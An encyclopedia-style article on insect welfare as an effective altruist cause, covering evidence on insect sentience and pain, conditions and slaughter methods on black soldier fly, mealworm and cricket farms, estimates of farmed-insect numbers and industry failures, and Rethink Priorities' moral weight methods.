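# Insect welfare as an effective altruist cause: sentience, farming and moral weight

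## 2009–2022: how insects became a cause, and the evidence that they feel pain

Insect welfare is the study of whether insects can feel anything, and of what people could do for the insects they farm, spray or otherwise affect. Since about 2009 it has grown into a small cause area within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money and work do the most good. A cause area is a broad problem that they compare with others, such as malaria or battery cages, when they allocate money and staff. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion board, has an *Insect welfare* tag for posts on which insects are sentient and which interventions would help them.

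Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Most of the dispute about insects is over whether they are sentient or have only nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, which can happen without felt pain. A person's hand jerks back from a hot pan before the burn starts to hurt, and an insect might conceivably have this kind of reflex without ever feeling pain. The difference matters because many people think moral status, or mattering morally for one's own sake, depends on sentience. On that view, if flies feel nothing, swatting them does not wrong them, no matter how many there are.

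### Numbers before evidence

Insects first drew attention because there are so many of them. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2009) argued that wild animals so outnumber those on farms, in laboratories and in homes that animal advocates should consider focusing on them. He also thought that life in nature probably holds more suffering than happiness. He would give up several years of his own life to avoid the average death in the wild, so he doubted that an animal that lives less than about three years could have more happiness than suffering. Because this was controversial, he offered a weaker premise that he thought sufficient: almost all the expected happiness and suffering in nature belongs to small animals such as minnows and insects. The adults live a few years at most and often only weeks, which leaves little time for pleasure to offset a painful death,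 and nearly all the young die within days or weeks of birth.

The expected number of animals that feel something is the number of animals multiplied by the chance that each one does. There are so many insects that this total can be enormous even if the chance is small. The chance must still be above zero, and Tomasik's argument requires it to be above zero for hatchlings, because they account for most of the deaths.

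He wanted activists to spread concern for wild animals rather than start re-engineering ecosystems, partly because he feared that later generations might carry wildlife to other planets, or simulate it, without considering what the animals would experience. The idea remained a fringe one for some years. The EA Forum's *Invertebrate welfare* page lists a 2015 post proposing humane pesticides as the most effective cause at the margin, and another from 31 December 2017 whose writer asked where to donate.

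### Fifty-three features

Between May 2018 and June 2019 Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group, investigated more systematically which invertebrates might be sentient. Its invertebrate team of Daniela Waldhorn, Marcus Davis, Peter Hurford and Jason Schukraft began with the philosophical problem of detecting pain in creatures that cannot report it. They then listed 53 features that might indicate a capacity for good and bad experiences. These covered anatomy and evolutionary history, responses to drugs, trade-offs between competing motives, learning, navigation, cognitive abilities such as tool use, and behaviour that looks like mood. The team also asked whether each feature can operate unconsciously in humans, because a feature that can is weaker evidence of sentience when found in a bee.

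Next they chose 18 groups of organisms. Twelve were invertebrates: honey bees, ants, fruit flies, cockroaches, spiders, crabs, crayfish, octopuses, sea hares, earthworms, moon jellyfish and the roundworm *C. elegans*. For comparison, they included chickens, cows and humans at one end, and plants, protists and prokaryotes (such as bacteria) at the other. They kept most of the animal groups narrow, down to a species, genus or family where possible. Schukraft later explained that if fifty arthropods each had just one feature, all different, an entry for "arthropods" would seem to have all fifty.

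For every combination of group and feature, they searched the literature and judged how likely the group was to have the feature. "Likely no" stood for a credence of up to 25%, "lean no" for 25 to 50%, "lean yes" for 50 to 75% and "likely yes" for above 75%. They wrote "not observed" if there were only indirect studies and the feature should have turned up in them but did not, and "unknown" if they found nothing. A "likely yes" meant only that the animal probably has the feature to some degree.

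The team did not publish a probability of sentience for each group because its members were split two to two on whether giving explicit numbers was a good idea. As a compromise, they waited until November 2019 and published an unofficial post, by Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues, in which each gave a personal view.

Waldhorn ranked octopuses highest, as "very probably" conscious. She rated honey bees, fruit flies, crabs and crayfish "probably" conscious. Bees learn well, communicate and lead complicated social lives, but she found little evidence that they have a pain system. Fruit flies behave more simply, but a 2019 study had found signs that they have chronic pain that outlasts the original injury. She rated ants, spiders and cockroaches "possibly" conscious, with the weakest case for cockroaches. Sea hares were "possibly no", and earthworms, roundworms and jellyfish were "probably no".

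Davis and Hurford published numerical estimates, with warnings. Davis gave wide ranges, trusted the order of the groups more than any single figure, and called it "probably foolhardy" to put his point estimates straight into a cost-effectiveness calculation. He was most surprised that conditioned learning turned up more or less everywhere the team looked, including in single-celled organisms and in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. He concluded that such learning isn't very impressive, rather than that sentience is everywhere, and largely disregarded it. Hurford came to think many invertebrates were much more likely to be conscious than he had supposed, because he struggled to name a kind of sophistication that cows and chickens show but honey bees don't. He kept some doubts. Journals tend to favour surprising findings, so the literature may overstate how clever insects are,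 and a future theory of consciousness might make behaviour count for much less.

Schukraft refused to give numbers at all. The 53 features are not equally important, he argued, and anyone who wanted to weight them would need an expert grasp of biology, philosophy and neuroscience. A score for one species of fruit fly is also of little practical use, since no realistic intervention targets one species of fruit fly. And he expected readers to lift the figures out and drop the caveats. Even a perfectly justified pair of scores, say 25% for social insects and 95% for birds, would not tell a donor which to help without some exchange rate between an insect's day and a bird's. (Rethink Priorities later attempted that too, and built probabilities of sentience into its estimates.)

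Rethink Priorities nevertheless recommended the cause. In a July 2019 profile, it judged invertebrate welfare by the movement's usual three tests: the size of a problem, how much others neglect it, and how far extra effort would help. On size, it estimated that between 1 and 10 quintillion insects are alive at any time (a quintillion is a billion billion). On neglect, it reported that the effective animal activism community gave less than 1% of its spending to invertebrates, and argued that the share should rise. The case was weak on the third test because nobody knew which interventions would do good. For the time being, money could only fund research, and not very much of it. Rethink Priorities presented this as an advantage, since a modest sum would fund the whole field.

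The profile aims only to show that insect sentience is "somewhat plausible", at a credence that may be well below 50%. That seemed enough because there are so many insects. With the low estimate of one quintillion insects and a 1% chance that they feel anything, the expected number of sentient insects is still over a million for every living human. This calculation leaves out how much each insect would count morally. Hurford was wary of such reasoning, and his reservations included "Pascal's mugging", the worry that a tiny probability of something vast can outweigh every other consideration.

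### Eight criteria, six orders

The standard citation for entomologists who doubted insect pain was *Do insects feel pain?*, a 1984 paper by Craig Eisemann and several co-authors. Rowe notes, in a summary of a recent reply to it, that other writers have cited it hundreds of times. Eisemann's group thought that insects lack nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful heat, pressure or chemicals, and that they have opioid receptors. In fact, insects have nociceptors and lack opioid receptors, as Faunalytics reports in *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain*.

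A full review of the newer evidence came in 2022, when Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, went through more than 350 studies. They used a framework that the philosopher Jonathan Birch and others had devised for the British government, which wanted to know whether octopuses and crabs can suffer. It has eight criteria, which Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, set out in full:

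1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or drugs against anxiety and depression, or the animal's own neurotransmitters, change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they dulled pain or distress.
5. It trades harm off against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain weighs both in a common currency.
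6. It protects itself flexibly, by tending, guarding or rubbing a wound, in a way that suggests it represents where on the body the harm is.
7. It learns about harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning, for instance by working out a new way to avoid it.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers, learns to prefer the place where they are, or puts them ahead of food.

Gibbons and her co-authors applied these to six orders, the large groups that biologists sort insects into. The exact counts for the lower-scoring adults come from a summary on the Chittka Lab's website. Lars Chittka, who heads the lab, was a co-author.

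| Order | Criteria met by adults | Criteria met by juveniles |
|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 | fewer than 3 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 | 3 or 4, in the last stage before the pupa |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 | fewer than 3 |
| Beetles | 2 | fewer than 3 |

Under the framework, meeting six criteria counts as "strong evidence" for pain and meeting three or four counts as "substantial evidence". Crabs and their relatives had met five and octopuses seven, and Parliament brought both under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. By the standard that persuaded the British government, the evidence for pain is stronger in adult flies and cockroaches than in crabs.

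The table shows how strong the evidence is for each group, not how much each group feels. When a reader asked about low scores under the summary that Barrett, Chittka and colleagues posted on the EA Forum, the entomologist Meghan Barrett, a co-author of the review, answered that the ratings express confidence that a group has passed or failed a criterion. The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect failed one, so a missing point almost always means that nobody has done the study, or nobody has done it well. Beetles are the largest order of insects, but they come last because so few people have tested them. Flies and cockroaches come first partly because they include standard laboratory animals. The cockroach had the weakest case of Waldhorn's four insects in 2019 but shares first place here, probably because of differences in the evidence assessed rather than any change in cockroaches.

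Barrett gave *C. elegans* as an example of an animal that could fail the criteria. It has 302 neurons, biologists have mapped every connection between them, and at least one philosopher of science has concluded that it lacks the integrating regions required by criterion 2. The review found, with very high confidence, that all the adult insects it covered have such regions. Barrett put particular weight on criterion 2 because many philosophers and scientists treat it, along with criteria 3 and 5, as more telling than the rest. She rejected the suggestion that more research would eventually turn every blank in the table into a pass, and said that the table does not give a specific probability of pain. Another commenter recalled that Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2017 report, had given two probabilities that fruit flies are conscious, 10% and 25%, and that the higher one was closer to his actual view.

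The column for juveniles matters because most insect farms kill larvae. Black soldier flies, the main species raised for animal feed, are killed as larvae, as are mealworms, which are young beetles. Crickets are the exception among farmed insects, since they have no larval stage and hatch as small versions of the adult. Fly larvae meet three or four criteria, but most of the data for any order came from one or two species, so conclusions about soldier fly larvae rely on evidence from fruit fly larvae. There is hardly any evidence on beetle larvae.

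### Hot feeders and burnt antennae

Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, gave injured and uninjured bees access to morphine, and the injured bees took no more of it than the others. Crump and colleagues think this proves little, because insects have no opioid receptors for morphine to act on. The morphine and the plain food were also available at the same time, so a bee might never have learned which feeder brought relief. Groening and her colleagues also described behaviour that would suggest more than a reflex, such as trading off harm avoidance against another need, or prolonged grooming of the injured body part. They wrote that there were no reports of such grooming, but researchers have since found both behaviours.

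The trade-off experiment came first. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let 41 bumblebees from eight colonies forage one at a time in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. Each pair had its own colour, pink or yellow. Each bee first made five to ten trips with every feeder at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, she foraged again with the first pair heated to 55 °C, which is hot enough to be noxious.

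When all four feeders offered the same sugar, the bees' visits to the heated pair fell from half the total to about 30%. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often the bees chose the heated ones. Bees prefer sweeter sugar even without heat, so the test was whether sugar strength affected their choices more when the rich feeders were hot. It did, but the result was borderline, since chance alone would produce a difference of that size about four times in a hundred. The bees also seem to have chosen from memory. They cannot judge the sugar without tasting it, yet landings without feeding dropped from 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last, which suggests that they had learned the feeders' colours or positions. A choice of that kind happens in the brain and cannot be produced by a reflex in the leg or antenna. Gibbons and colleagues called the results consistent with a capacity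 for pain but "not a formal proof".

In 2024, *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* reported evidence of wound-tending. Bees touched on one antenna with a 65 °C probe groomed that antenna more than the other for about two minutes. Bees given only a harmless touch showed no such preference.

A team at the University of Sydney then studied the same question in house crickets, which people farm by the hundreds of billions, and published the result in May 2026. They bought 40 male and 40 female crickets from a pet supplier. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* describes the three conditions each cricket went through, in random order: five seconds of contact between one antenna and a soldering iron at 65 °C, the same contact with a cold iron, and handling with no iron. The heat was enough to activate nociceptors without causing lasting damage. The researchers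 filmed each cricket for ten minutes, and the people who scored the films did not know which treatment it had received.

Crickets touched on one antenna with a hot iron groomed it for 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 seconds after a cold iron and 3.4 seconds after handling alone, according to *This is what it sounds like when crickets cry*, a trade newsletter's account of the paper. They groomed mainly the heated antenna, but after a cold touch they groomed both about equally. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, the preprint of the study, also reports that neither sex nor a more stressful environment made a difference. In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, two of the researchers, Thomas White and Kate Lynch, compared the behaviour to nursing a burned hand.

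The design is careful and the effect is clear but small, at 13.5 seconds out of ten minutes. It might also have an explanation other than pain. Crickets clean their antennae to keep them working. Heat might make an antenna send odd signals, and a cricket might then clean it to restore its function. The cold iron controls for touch but does not rule this out. A test with a local anaesthetic, or one in which the cricket had to give something up in order to groom, would be more informative.

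In *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, researchers traced nerve cells in the fruit fly's abdomen that respond to heat above 40 °C and found that they connect most strongly to neurons running up to the brain. Two classes of those neurons drive a quick escape, and a third supports continued avoidance. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* studies lasting oversensitivity after injury in an ant. Among insects, researchers had previously examined this only in fruit flies.

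### An animal without a cortex

Many people consider this evidence irrelevant because insects have no cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. Beijer (2026) repeated the objection in *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy* in September 2026, answering a blogger who had given insects a better than even chance of feeling pain. He wrote that pain is a signal that one may or may not consciously experience, which is why doctors distract patients as the needle goes in. In mammals, the experience has a lot to do with the cortex, and anaesthesia that disrupts communication there can abolish it. He added that insects' behaviour can't make up for the lack of a cortex, since everyone agrees that reacting to pain is different from experiencing it.

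The premise about mammals is reasonable, but it doesn't show that other animals need a cerebral cortex to feel pain. Octopuses and crabs don't have one either. In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein proposed how insects might have experiences without a cortex. They argued that the most basic kind of experience in vertebrates depends on the midbrain, which combines information about the state of the body, its position and its surroundings into a single model that guides action. Structures in the insect brain, including the central complex, perform a similar function. If that function produces experience, insects may have it too. The weak point is the claim about the midbrain, which many neuroscientists reject, arguing that experience depends on the cortex. Other theories set different limits. Nicholas Humphrey's, discussed in a 2023 EA Forum post, attributes experience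 only to mammals and birds.

Beijer is half right about behaviour. No behaviour proves that an animal feels pain, as Crump and colleagues acknowledge, but several signs together can make it very likely. They give the example of an injured dog that limps, licks the wound, avoids the place where it got hurt and looks for painkillers. The strength of each sign as evidence depends on what else could produce it. Pulling away from heat is very weak evidence, and simple conditioning is not much stronger, given Davis's mouse with the severed spine. The bumblebees' choice is stronger evidence because it rules out explanations that don't involve the brain, but the brain could still weigh the options without feeling anything.

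Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* tries to close that gap by arguing that pain is the simplest explanation of why nociception motivates animals so powerfully, so without a clear alternative we should assume that insects feel it. This assumes that strong motivation requires feeling, which a sceptic denies. A well-supported theory of which brain processes people feel, and why, might settle the disagreement in a way that more experiments with hot feeders won't.

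In the end, Beijer suspects only that insects "probably do not experience pain in the same way that humans do". Someone can accept that and still think there is a one in ten chance that they experience something bad, which is enough for the case Rethink Priorities made in 2019. To refute that case on the grounds that insects lack a cortex, a critic would have to be close to certain that nothing else can perform the cortex's function.

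## 2020–2026: insect farming, its effects on welfare and its financial troubles

If there is even a one in ten chance that insects can suffer, insect farms are an obvious concern, because farmers decide what the insects eat, how closely they live together and how they die.

### From egg to feed

The black soldier fly comes from the American tropics, and its larvae eat almost anything, including carrion and manure. Farms publish little about their methods, which vary a good deal, but *Welfare considerations for farming black soldier flies* (Barrett, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly typical cycle. A female lays 600 to 700 eggs, usually in strips of cardboard or wood. They hatch in four or five days, and the young larvae start in a nursery, sometimes on better food than they will get later. At five days old, most move to shallow pans, about 40,000 to the square metre, where they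 live in and eat a layer of feed up to 5 cm deep. The feed is usually vegetable, dairy or bakery by-products, spent brewery grain, or ordinary animal feed. The larvae grow for ten to twenty days, then workers or machines sieve them out and the farm kills nearly all of them.

The few larvae that the farm keeps for breeding pupate in the dark and emerge as flies, which live in mesh cages that sometimes hold thousands. They mate at about two days old, lay eggs at about four and die within two weeks. At one plant in Indonesia, only 70% of eggs hatched, 70% of larvae survived to pupate and 80% of pupae became adults. Meghan Barrett notes in Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Considerations for Farmed Black Soldier Flies* that laboratories often keep nearly 90% of larvae alive.

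Farms sell the larvae live, dried or ground into meal. Pet food is the main market now, and the industry hopes to supply far more to fish and chicken farms. People eat very few soldier flies.

Mealworm farms also keep a separate breeding colony of beetles. The larvae eat mostly bran and vegetables and take ten to twelve weeks to reach slaughter, several times as long as soldier flies. Barrett's team recommends giving them more protein and handling them under red light, because ordinary light stresses them (summarised in Barrett Lab's *Breaking new ground in insect neurobiology & welfare*). Crickets have no larval stage, so farms breed from the same kind of animal that they sell, though they keep some of the young for breeding, in warmer, damper containers. Crickets live in bins full of egg cartons to climb on, and reach full size in seven or eight weeks.

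### Crowding, hunger and disease

Nobody can measure how a larva feels, so Barrett and colleagues relied mostly on death rates, which they call a "very coarse proxy" for welfare. If a third of the animals die, something is probably wrong, but survival and fast growth are much weaker evidence that the animals are doing well. *Challenges in farmed insect welfare beyond the question of sentience* notes that breeders have raised the growth rate of broiler chickens by over 300%, causing painful skeletal disorders.

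Crowding may be one of the lesser welfare problems on insect farms, though it is the most visible. Soldier fly larvae naturally gather in masses, avoid light and may benefit from sharing gut microbes. Lewis Bollard, who then led farm animal welfare work at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *The Promise and Perils of Insect Farming* (2021) that crowded, damp, dark farms are closer to many insects' natural habitat than sheds are to the forests where pigs and chickens evolved.

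Crowding can still harm larvae, though. In one experiment, survival was 10% higher with one or two larvae per cubic centimetre than with ten. Feeding larvae also produce heat, and in unpublished measurements one crowded bin reached 42 °C, which kills all the larvae if it lasts. Cattaneo, Belperio and colleagues (2024), in *Black Soldier Fly Larvae's Optimal Feed Intake and Rearing Density*, compared 5, 10 and 15 larvae per square centimetre, but they too judged welfare indirectly, by how the larvae performed. A choice test would be more useful because it could show which density larvae would choose, while these trials can only show the density at which they start to die or stop growing.

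The argument from natural habits is weaker for the adults. Wild males gather by the hundred to compete for females, but a caged male that loses a fight can't leave as a wild one can. Courtship displays are also rarer in cages one metre across than in three-metre ones. Barrett and colleagues recommend at least three cubic metres for no more than 100 flies, which would be a drastic change for farms that keep thousands in a cage.

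Cannibalism seems to depend on food and crowding. Breeders say that well-kept soldier fly larvae rarely eat each other, but in one study 47% of older larvae given limited food did. Only 7% did when they had no food at all, perhaps because attacking another larva is riskier for a starving one. Larvae also eat adult flies, but farms can prevent this by housing them separately, as most already do. The problem is worse among crickets, which attack each other when densely packed or short of chitin, the material of their shells. Farmers time the cricket harvest partly to avoid a mass die-off.

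The evidence on disease conflicts. In 2015, twenty soldier fly producers reported no large outbreaks, and the larvae have an unusually strong immune system, which lets them live in filth. They also naturally tolerate crowding, but that does not stop an infection from spreading among them. According to a producer's guide, a virus usually kills over 90% of the larvae it infects, and parasitic wasps at a plant in Ghana killed 52% of pupae on average. Producers have little reason to advertise such losses, so the 2015 reports are not very reassuring.

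The best-supported complaint is that most farms give adult flies water but no food. Breeders commonly believe that the adults don't eat. Barrett traces this belief to a misreading of a 2002 paper, which showed only that females can reproduce without eating. Adults have working guts and drink sugar water readily. In one experiment, unmated flies lived 21 or 22 days on water alone and 48 to 73 days with sugar. The flies without sugar probably starved, which makes their early deaths a welfare concern even though a longer life isn't always a better one. Some researchers have nevertheless recommended withholding food because hungry flies lay their eggs sooner. The practice affects only the small share of flies that farms keep for breeding, but the evidence for pain is stronger in adult flies than in larvae.

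Farmers also withhold food from many larvae for a day or two before slaughter so that their guts will empty. This harm looks pointless, because it takes 84 hours for 99% of larvae to empty their guts, and fasting didn't reduce the number of microbes in the product when researchers checked.

### Heat, cold and the meat grinder

Farms kill larvae by boiling, baking, microwaving, freezing, suffocating or shredding them. No binding standard specifies which method farms must use. *Edible Insects as Food* describes interviews with British insect farmers, one of whom said that they had to "make it up".

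Because no one had measured how each slaughter method affects welfare, Barrett and colleagues ranked the methods by how quickly they probably kill. Boiling water, liquid nitrogen and shredding ranked highest, since each should destroy a larva's nervous system almost at once. Ovens at 60 to 65 °C take from many seconds to a few minutes, sunshine takes hours, and suffocation can take days. Ordinary freezing may be less gentle than its reputation suggests. Cold slows insects down but has no known painkilling effect, and in an experiment on adult honey bees only 76% were dead after ten minutes at −20 °C.

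Bollard objected to boiling because the American Veterinary Medical Association doesn't consider it humane for invertebrates. That objection is fair for a lobster, but a larva weighing a fifth of a gram heats through far faster, as long as the water stays hot. A large batch of cold larvae can cool the water considerably.

Shredding now has better evidence behind it. Researchers put half-kilogram batches of soldier fly larvae through an ordinary meat grinder and estimated that 84% died within a second when the plate had 2.55 mm holes, but only 54% when it had 12 mm holes. With the fine plate, most of the larvae that didn't die that quickly were stuck behind the blade at the end of a run. Of those that got through, 99% died within a second, so pushing vegetables or other filler through at the end should solve most of the problem. The larvae spent nearly four seconds in the machine, so the test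 can't rule out earlier injuries.

Stunning the larvae before killing them would make the speed of death less important. The Arthropoda Foundation raises money for insect welfare science, which it says ordinary science funders won't support. In *Support Critical Research on Insect Welfare* it sought about $67,000 for a laboratory to develop cheap electrical stunning for soldier fly larvae. The hard part will be showing that a stunned larva is unconscious and not merely paralysed. Carbon dioxide already raises this doubt, because it stops insects moving by blocking signals from nerve to muscle, and some vets question whether it dulls pain at all.

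### From tonnes to trillions

In 2020 Abraham Rowe of Rethink Priorities estimated that farms raise 1 to 1.2 trillion insects a year for food and feed, with 79 to 94 billion alive on an average day. The annual figure includes 250 to 300 billion that die before sale. The daily figure is much smaller because farmed insects live only for weeks, so a farm can raise several generations a year.

The Dutch bank Rabobank, one of the more cautious forecasters at the time, expected the market to grow from about 10,000 tonnes a year to 500,000 by 2030. In Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* (2024), Sagar Shah based his forecast instead on the money that companies had raised. He projected how much more they would raise, subtracted investment he expected to fail, allowed for construction time and divided by the cost of building capacity. That cost ranged from $2,700 per yearly tonne,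 at a plant in Vietnam, to $19,000 at one in the Netherlands. As a rough illustration, if $2.5 billion were invested by 2026 and a quarter of it were lost, the rest would build about 220,000 tonnes of yearly capacity at $8,500 per tonne. Shah's median for 2030 was 221,000 tonnes, less than half of Rabobank's figure.

The conversion from tonnes to animals is short:

larvae killed = tonnes of dried larvae × share that is dry matter ÷ dry weight of one larva

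Dried larvae still contain some water, so about 86% of their weight is dry matter. This means 221,000 tonnes of dried larvae contain 190 billion grams of dry matter. At around 49 mg of dry matter per larva, that is 3.9 trillion larvae, or 17 to 18 million per tonne. The estimate depends heavily on the weight per larva, for which Shah's plausible range is 34 to 69 mg. Farms that grew larvae twice as heavy would kill half as many for the same tonnage.

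To estimate how many farmed insects are alive at one time, Shah assumed lifespans of 10 to 28 days for soldier flies and 70 to 84 days for mealworms. His median estimate was 293 billion. Mealworms are a minority of the insects killed but about half of those alive at one time, because they live much longer.

In May 2025, writing for Rethink Priorities, Hannah McKay and Shah extended the forecast to 2033 and added broiler chickens, farmed fish and shrimps. They expected farms to kill 5.9 trillion animals from all these groups in 2033, including 4.9 trillion insects and 763 billion shrimps. About 95% of the total would be invertebrates.

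| Estimate | Insects included | In a year | Alive at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowe, 2020 | All farmed for food and feed | 1–1.2 trillion raised | 79–94 billion |
| McKay and Shah, for 2023 | Soldier flies and mealworms | 472 billion killed (51 billion–2.6 trillion) | 38 billion |
| Shah, for 2025 | Soldier flies and mealworms | 1.9 trillion killed (0.4–7.1 trillion) | 142 billion |
| Shah, for 2030 | Soldier flies and mealworms | 3.9 trillion killed (1.5–13 trillion) | 293 billion |
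| McKay and Shah, for 2033 | Soldier flies and mealworms | 4.9 trillion killed (1.8–17.3 trillion) | 417 billion |

The drop between the first two rows comes from Rowe's broader count, which included crickets and other species as well as insects that died early, rather than from a real decline. Shah's figures leave out early deaths and breeding stock, so they understate deaths at any given output. McKay and Shah call their numbers "rough-and-ready". Their report puts the 2023 total for all four groups at 1.6 trillion, but the rows of its table add up to 1.1 trillion.

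The 95% figure depends less on the estimate of insect numbers than the 5.9 trillion figure does. If the number of insects were at the low end of its estimated range, invertebrates would still make up about 91% of the total. Even with no insects, they would make up about three quarters because there are so many shrimp.

### The bankruptcies

Investment was already falling when Shah made his projection. Insect companies raised $539 million in 2022, $306 million in 2023 and $64 million in the first half of 2024. The South African producer AgriProtein had collapsed in 2021, and the American mealworm company Beta Hatch had closed in 2023. Ynsect, a French mealworm company that had attracted over a quarter of all disclosed funding, sought court protection in 2024 and went into liquidation in December 2025.

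Insect farming companies had mixed results in 2026. Innovafeed, a French soldier fly producer, raised new money in June and cut jobs, and InsectBiotech secured funding in August. In December, Invers, a French mealworm company, entered receivership. Producers mostly blame the industry's financial troubles on haste and expensive capital. Kees Aarts, who runs the Dutch company Protix, told AgFunderNews that investors had "pushed" start-ups to move too quickly.

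Shah's model assumes that 15 to 40% of investment produces no capacity. By late 2024, about 36% had gone to companies that had closed or sought court protection. That is near the top of his range, although a buyer can restart a bankrupt company's plant. The larger problem is that he projected capacity, not production. *Is It Time to Care About Insect Welfare?* reports that Entosystem, a soldier fly farm in Quebec, was running at around 40% of capacity when a reporter visited. If the whole industry ran at that rate in 2030, Shah's median of 3.9 trillion deaths would fall to about 1.6 trillion.

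So the lower half of his range now looks more likely. The number alive at one time may fall furthest short, because two of the failed companies raised mealworms, which live longer. But 1.6 trillion insects is more than seven times the number of broiler chickens and farmed fish killed in 2023.

### Reform or opposition

Producers defend insect farming mainly on environmental grounds. Larvae can turn food waste into protein efficiently, in theory producing a kilogram of edible insect from 2.3 kg of dry waste. They might also replace fishmeal and soy, and cut the emissions from rotting waste. Some insect farming does use food waste, and one Chinese plant processes up to 200 tonnes of it a day.

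Bollard replied that most large farms don't use waste. They use grain, or by-products that other farm animals would otherwise eat, and feeding corn to insects and then insects to chickens wastes more than feeding the corn directly to chickens. He also didn't expect insect meal to save wild fish, because demand for fishmeal far exceeds the catch. Fish farms would buy the insects as well as the fishmeal, and expand. His reply is convincing for farms that use grain, but much less so for farms that use kitchen scraps nobody else wants.

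He favoured opposing the industry while it was small. Chicken farming in the 1930s and fish farming in the 1980s grew almost unopposed until they were too powerful to undo. Insect farms still depended on permission to sell into new markets and on generous terms from governments and socially minded investors, and blocking deregulation is easier than winning a new rule. The bankruptcies strengthen his case because a fragile industry is easier to stop, but they also weaken it because high costs may be stopping the industry without campaigners.

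Barrett also argues for reform now because companies are buying slaughter machines that they will use for decades. A standard agreed before they buy costs far less than one that makes them replace equipment. Some improvements would pay for themselves. Blanching larvae in hot water kills microbes and keeps the fat from going rancid as quickly, and dropping the fast before slaughter saves time. At least some producers are willing to improve welfare. Christopher Warburton, Entosystem's chief science officer, recalled that nobody treated welfare as an issue when he joined the industry eight years earlier, but his company now tries to take account of it.

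Opposing insect farming makes most sense if a farmed insect's life is bad overall, and no one knows whether it is. Tomasik's argument about short lives suggests that it is, because a larva has perhaps three weeks of eating to make up for its death, but the argument is much weaker if the death takes under a second. Reforming the farms requires only the weaker assumption that a quick death is better than a slow one. The main risk of reform is that a humane label would help the industry grow, and with trillions of animals involved, a little extra growth could outweigh the improvement. That risk is smallest for changes customers never hear about. For example, a group that campaigns to keep insects out of chicken feed can still ask existing farms to run some vegetables through the grinder at the end of the day.

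## 2021–2026: estimating how much an insect's welfare counts

Whether a quicker death for a trillion larvae is worth more than better housing for hens depends partly on how much a larva can suffer, which the probability that it is sentient doesn't measure. Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, notes that someone could be certain that insects feel pain and still think they feel too little of it to take priority. He doesn't defend that view, but he thinks people who disagree about how to divide money between species should argue about how intensely animals feel rather than how likely they are to feel anything.

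Rethink Priorities tried to estimate that intensity in its Moral Weight Project, which began in May 2021 under the philosopher Bob Fischer. A moral weight is how much a species' welfare counts compared with that of other species.

### What the project estimates

The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It also assumes unitarianism, on which equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. If both are true, a fly's suffering matters less than a person's only if there is less of it. A species' moral weight is then the amount of welfare that its members are capable of:

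capacity for welfare = welfare range × lifespan

The welfare range is the gap between the best and the worst that an animal can feel at any one moment, given here as a fraction of the human range. Rethink Priorities sets the top of the human range at the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is well below ecstasy.

Suppose a fly has a welfare range 0.013 times a human's and lives for 20 days, while a human lives for 80 years. The fly's lifetime capacity for welfare is then about one 110,000th of the human's. Few decisions depend on that figure, because donors rarely choose between creating flies and creating people. They more often want to know how much suffering a reform prevents, which depends on the welfare range and how long the reform helps.

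Many effective altruist organisations measure benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy human life lost. To convert animal welfare into this unit, the project assumes symmetry, meaning that the worst state is as far below neutral as the best is above it. Averting one DALY then equals a gain of the positive half of the human welfare range for one year. The symmetry assumption affects this conversion but not the welfare ranges themselves.

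### From traits to numbers

Nobody can measure the intensity of pain directly across species, so the team used observable traits as proxies. It chose them by asking what pleasure and pain might be for. These feelings might represent how good or bad an animal's situation is, let it compare different options on a single scale, or help it learn. On any of these theories, an animal with richer perceptions, harder decisions or more varied emotions might also have more intense feelings.

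The reviewers, who included entomologists, fish researchers and comparative psychologists, searched the literature for more than 90 such traits in 11 farmed species. They used the same scale, from "likely no" to "likely yes", as the 2019 survey of invertebrates. When they checked their work, they saw that they had given honey bees a "lean yes" and pigs a "lean no" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C). They had held pigs to a higher standard, so they changed the pigs' rating to "lean yes".

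Laura Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned these judgements into numbers using Monte Carlo simulation. For each animal, a program randomly chose 10,000 times which traits the animal had. The program drew each trait's probability from the range of credences behind the trait's label and treated "unknown" traits as absent. Traits that the team felt sure were relevant counted five times as much as the rest. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* presents this technique in a scientific journal.

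Eight models then converted each set of traits into a score and divided it by the human score, assuming that humans have every trait. The simplest model adds the traits up. Another cubes the total, so an animal with half the human total gets an eighth of the human range instead of half. The "undiluted experience" model divides traits related to feeling by traits related to thinking, and it can give an animal a wider range than a human has. A ninth model ignores the traits and divides the animal's number of neurons by the human number. All nine models had equal weight.

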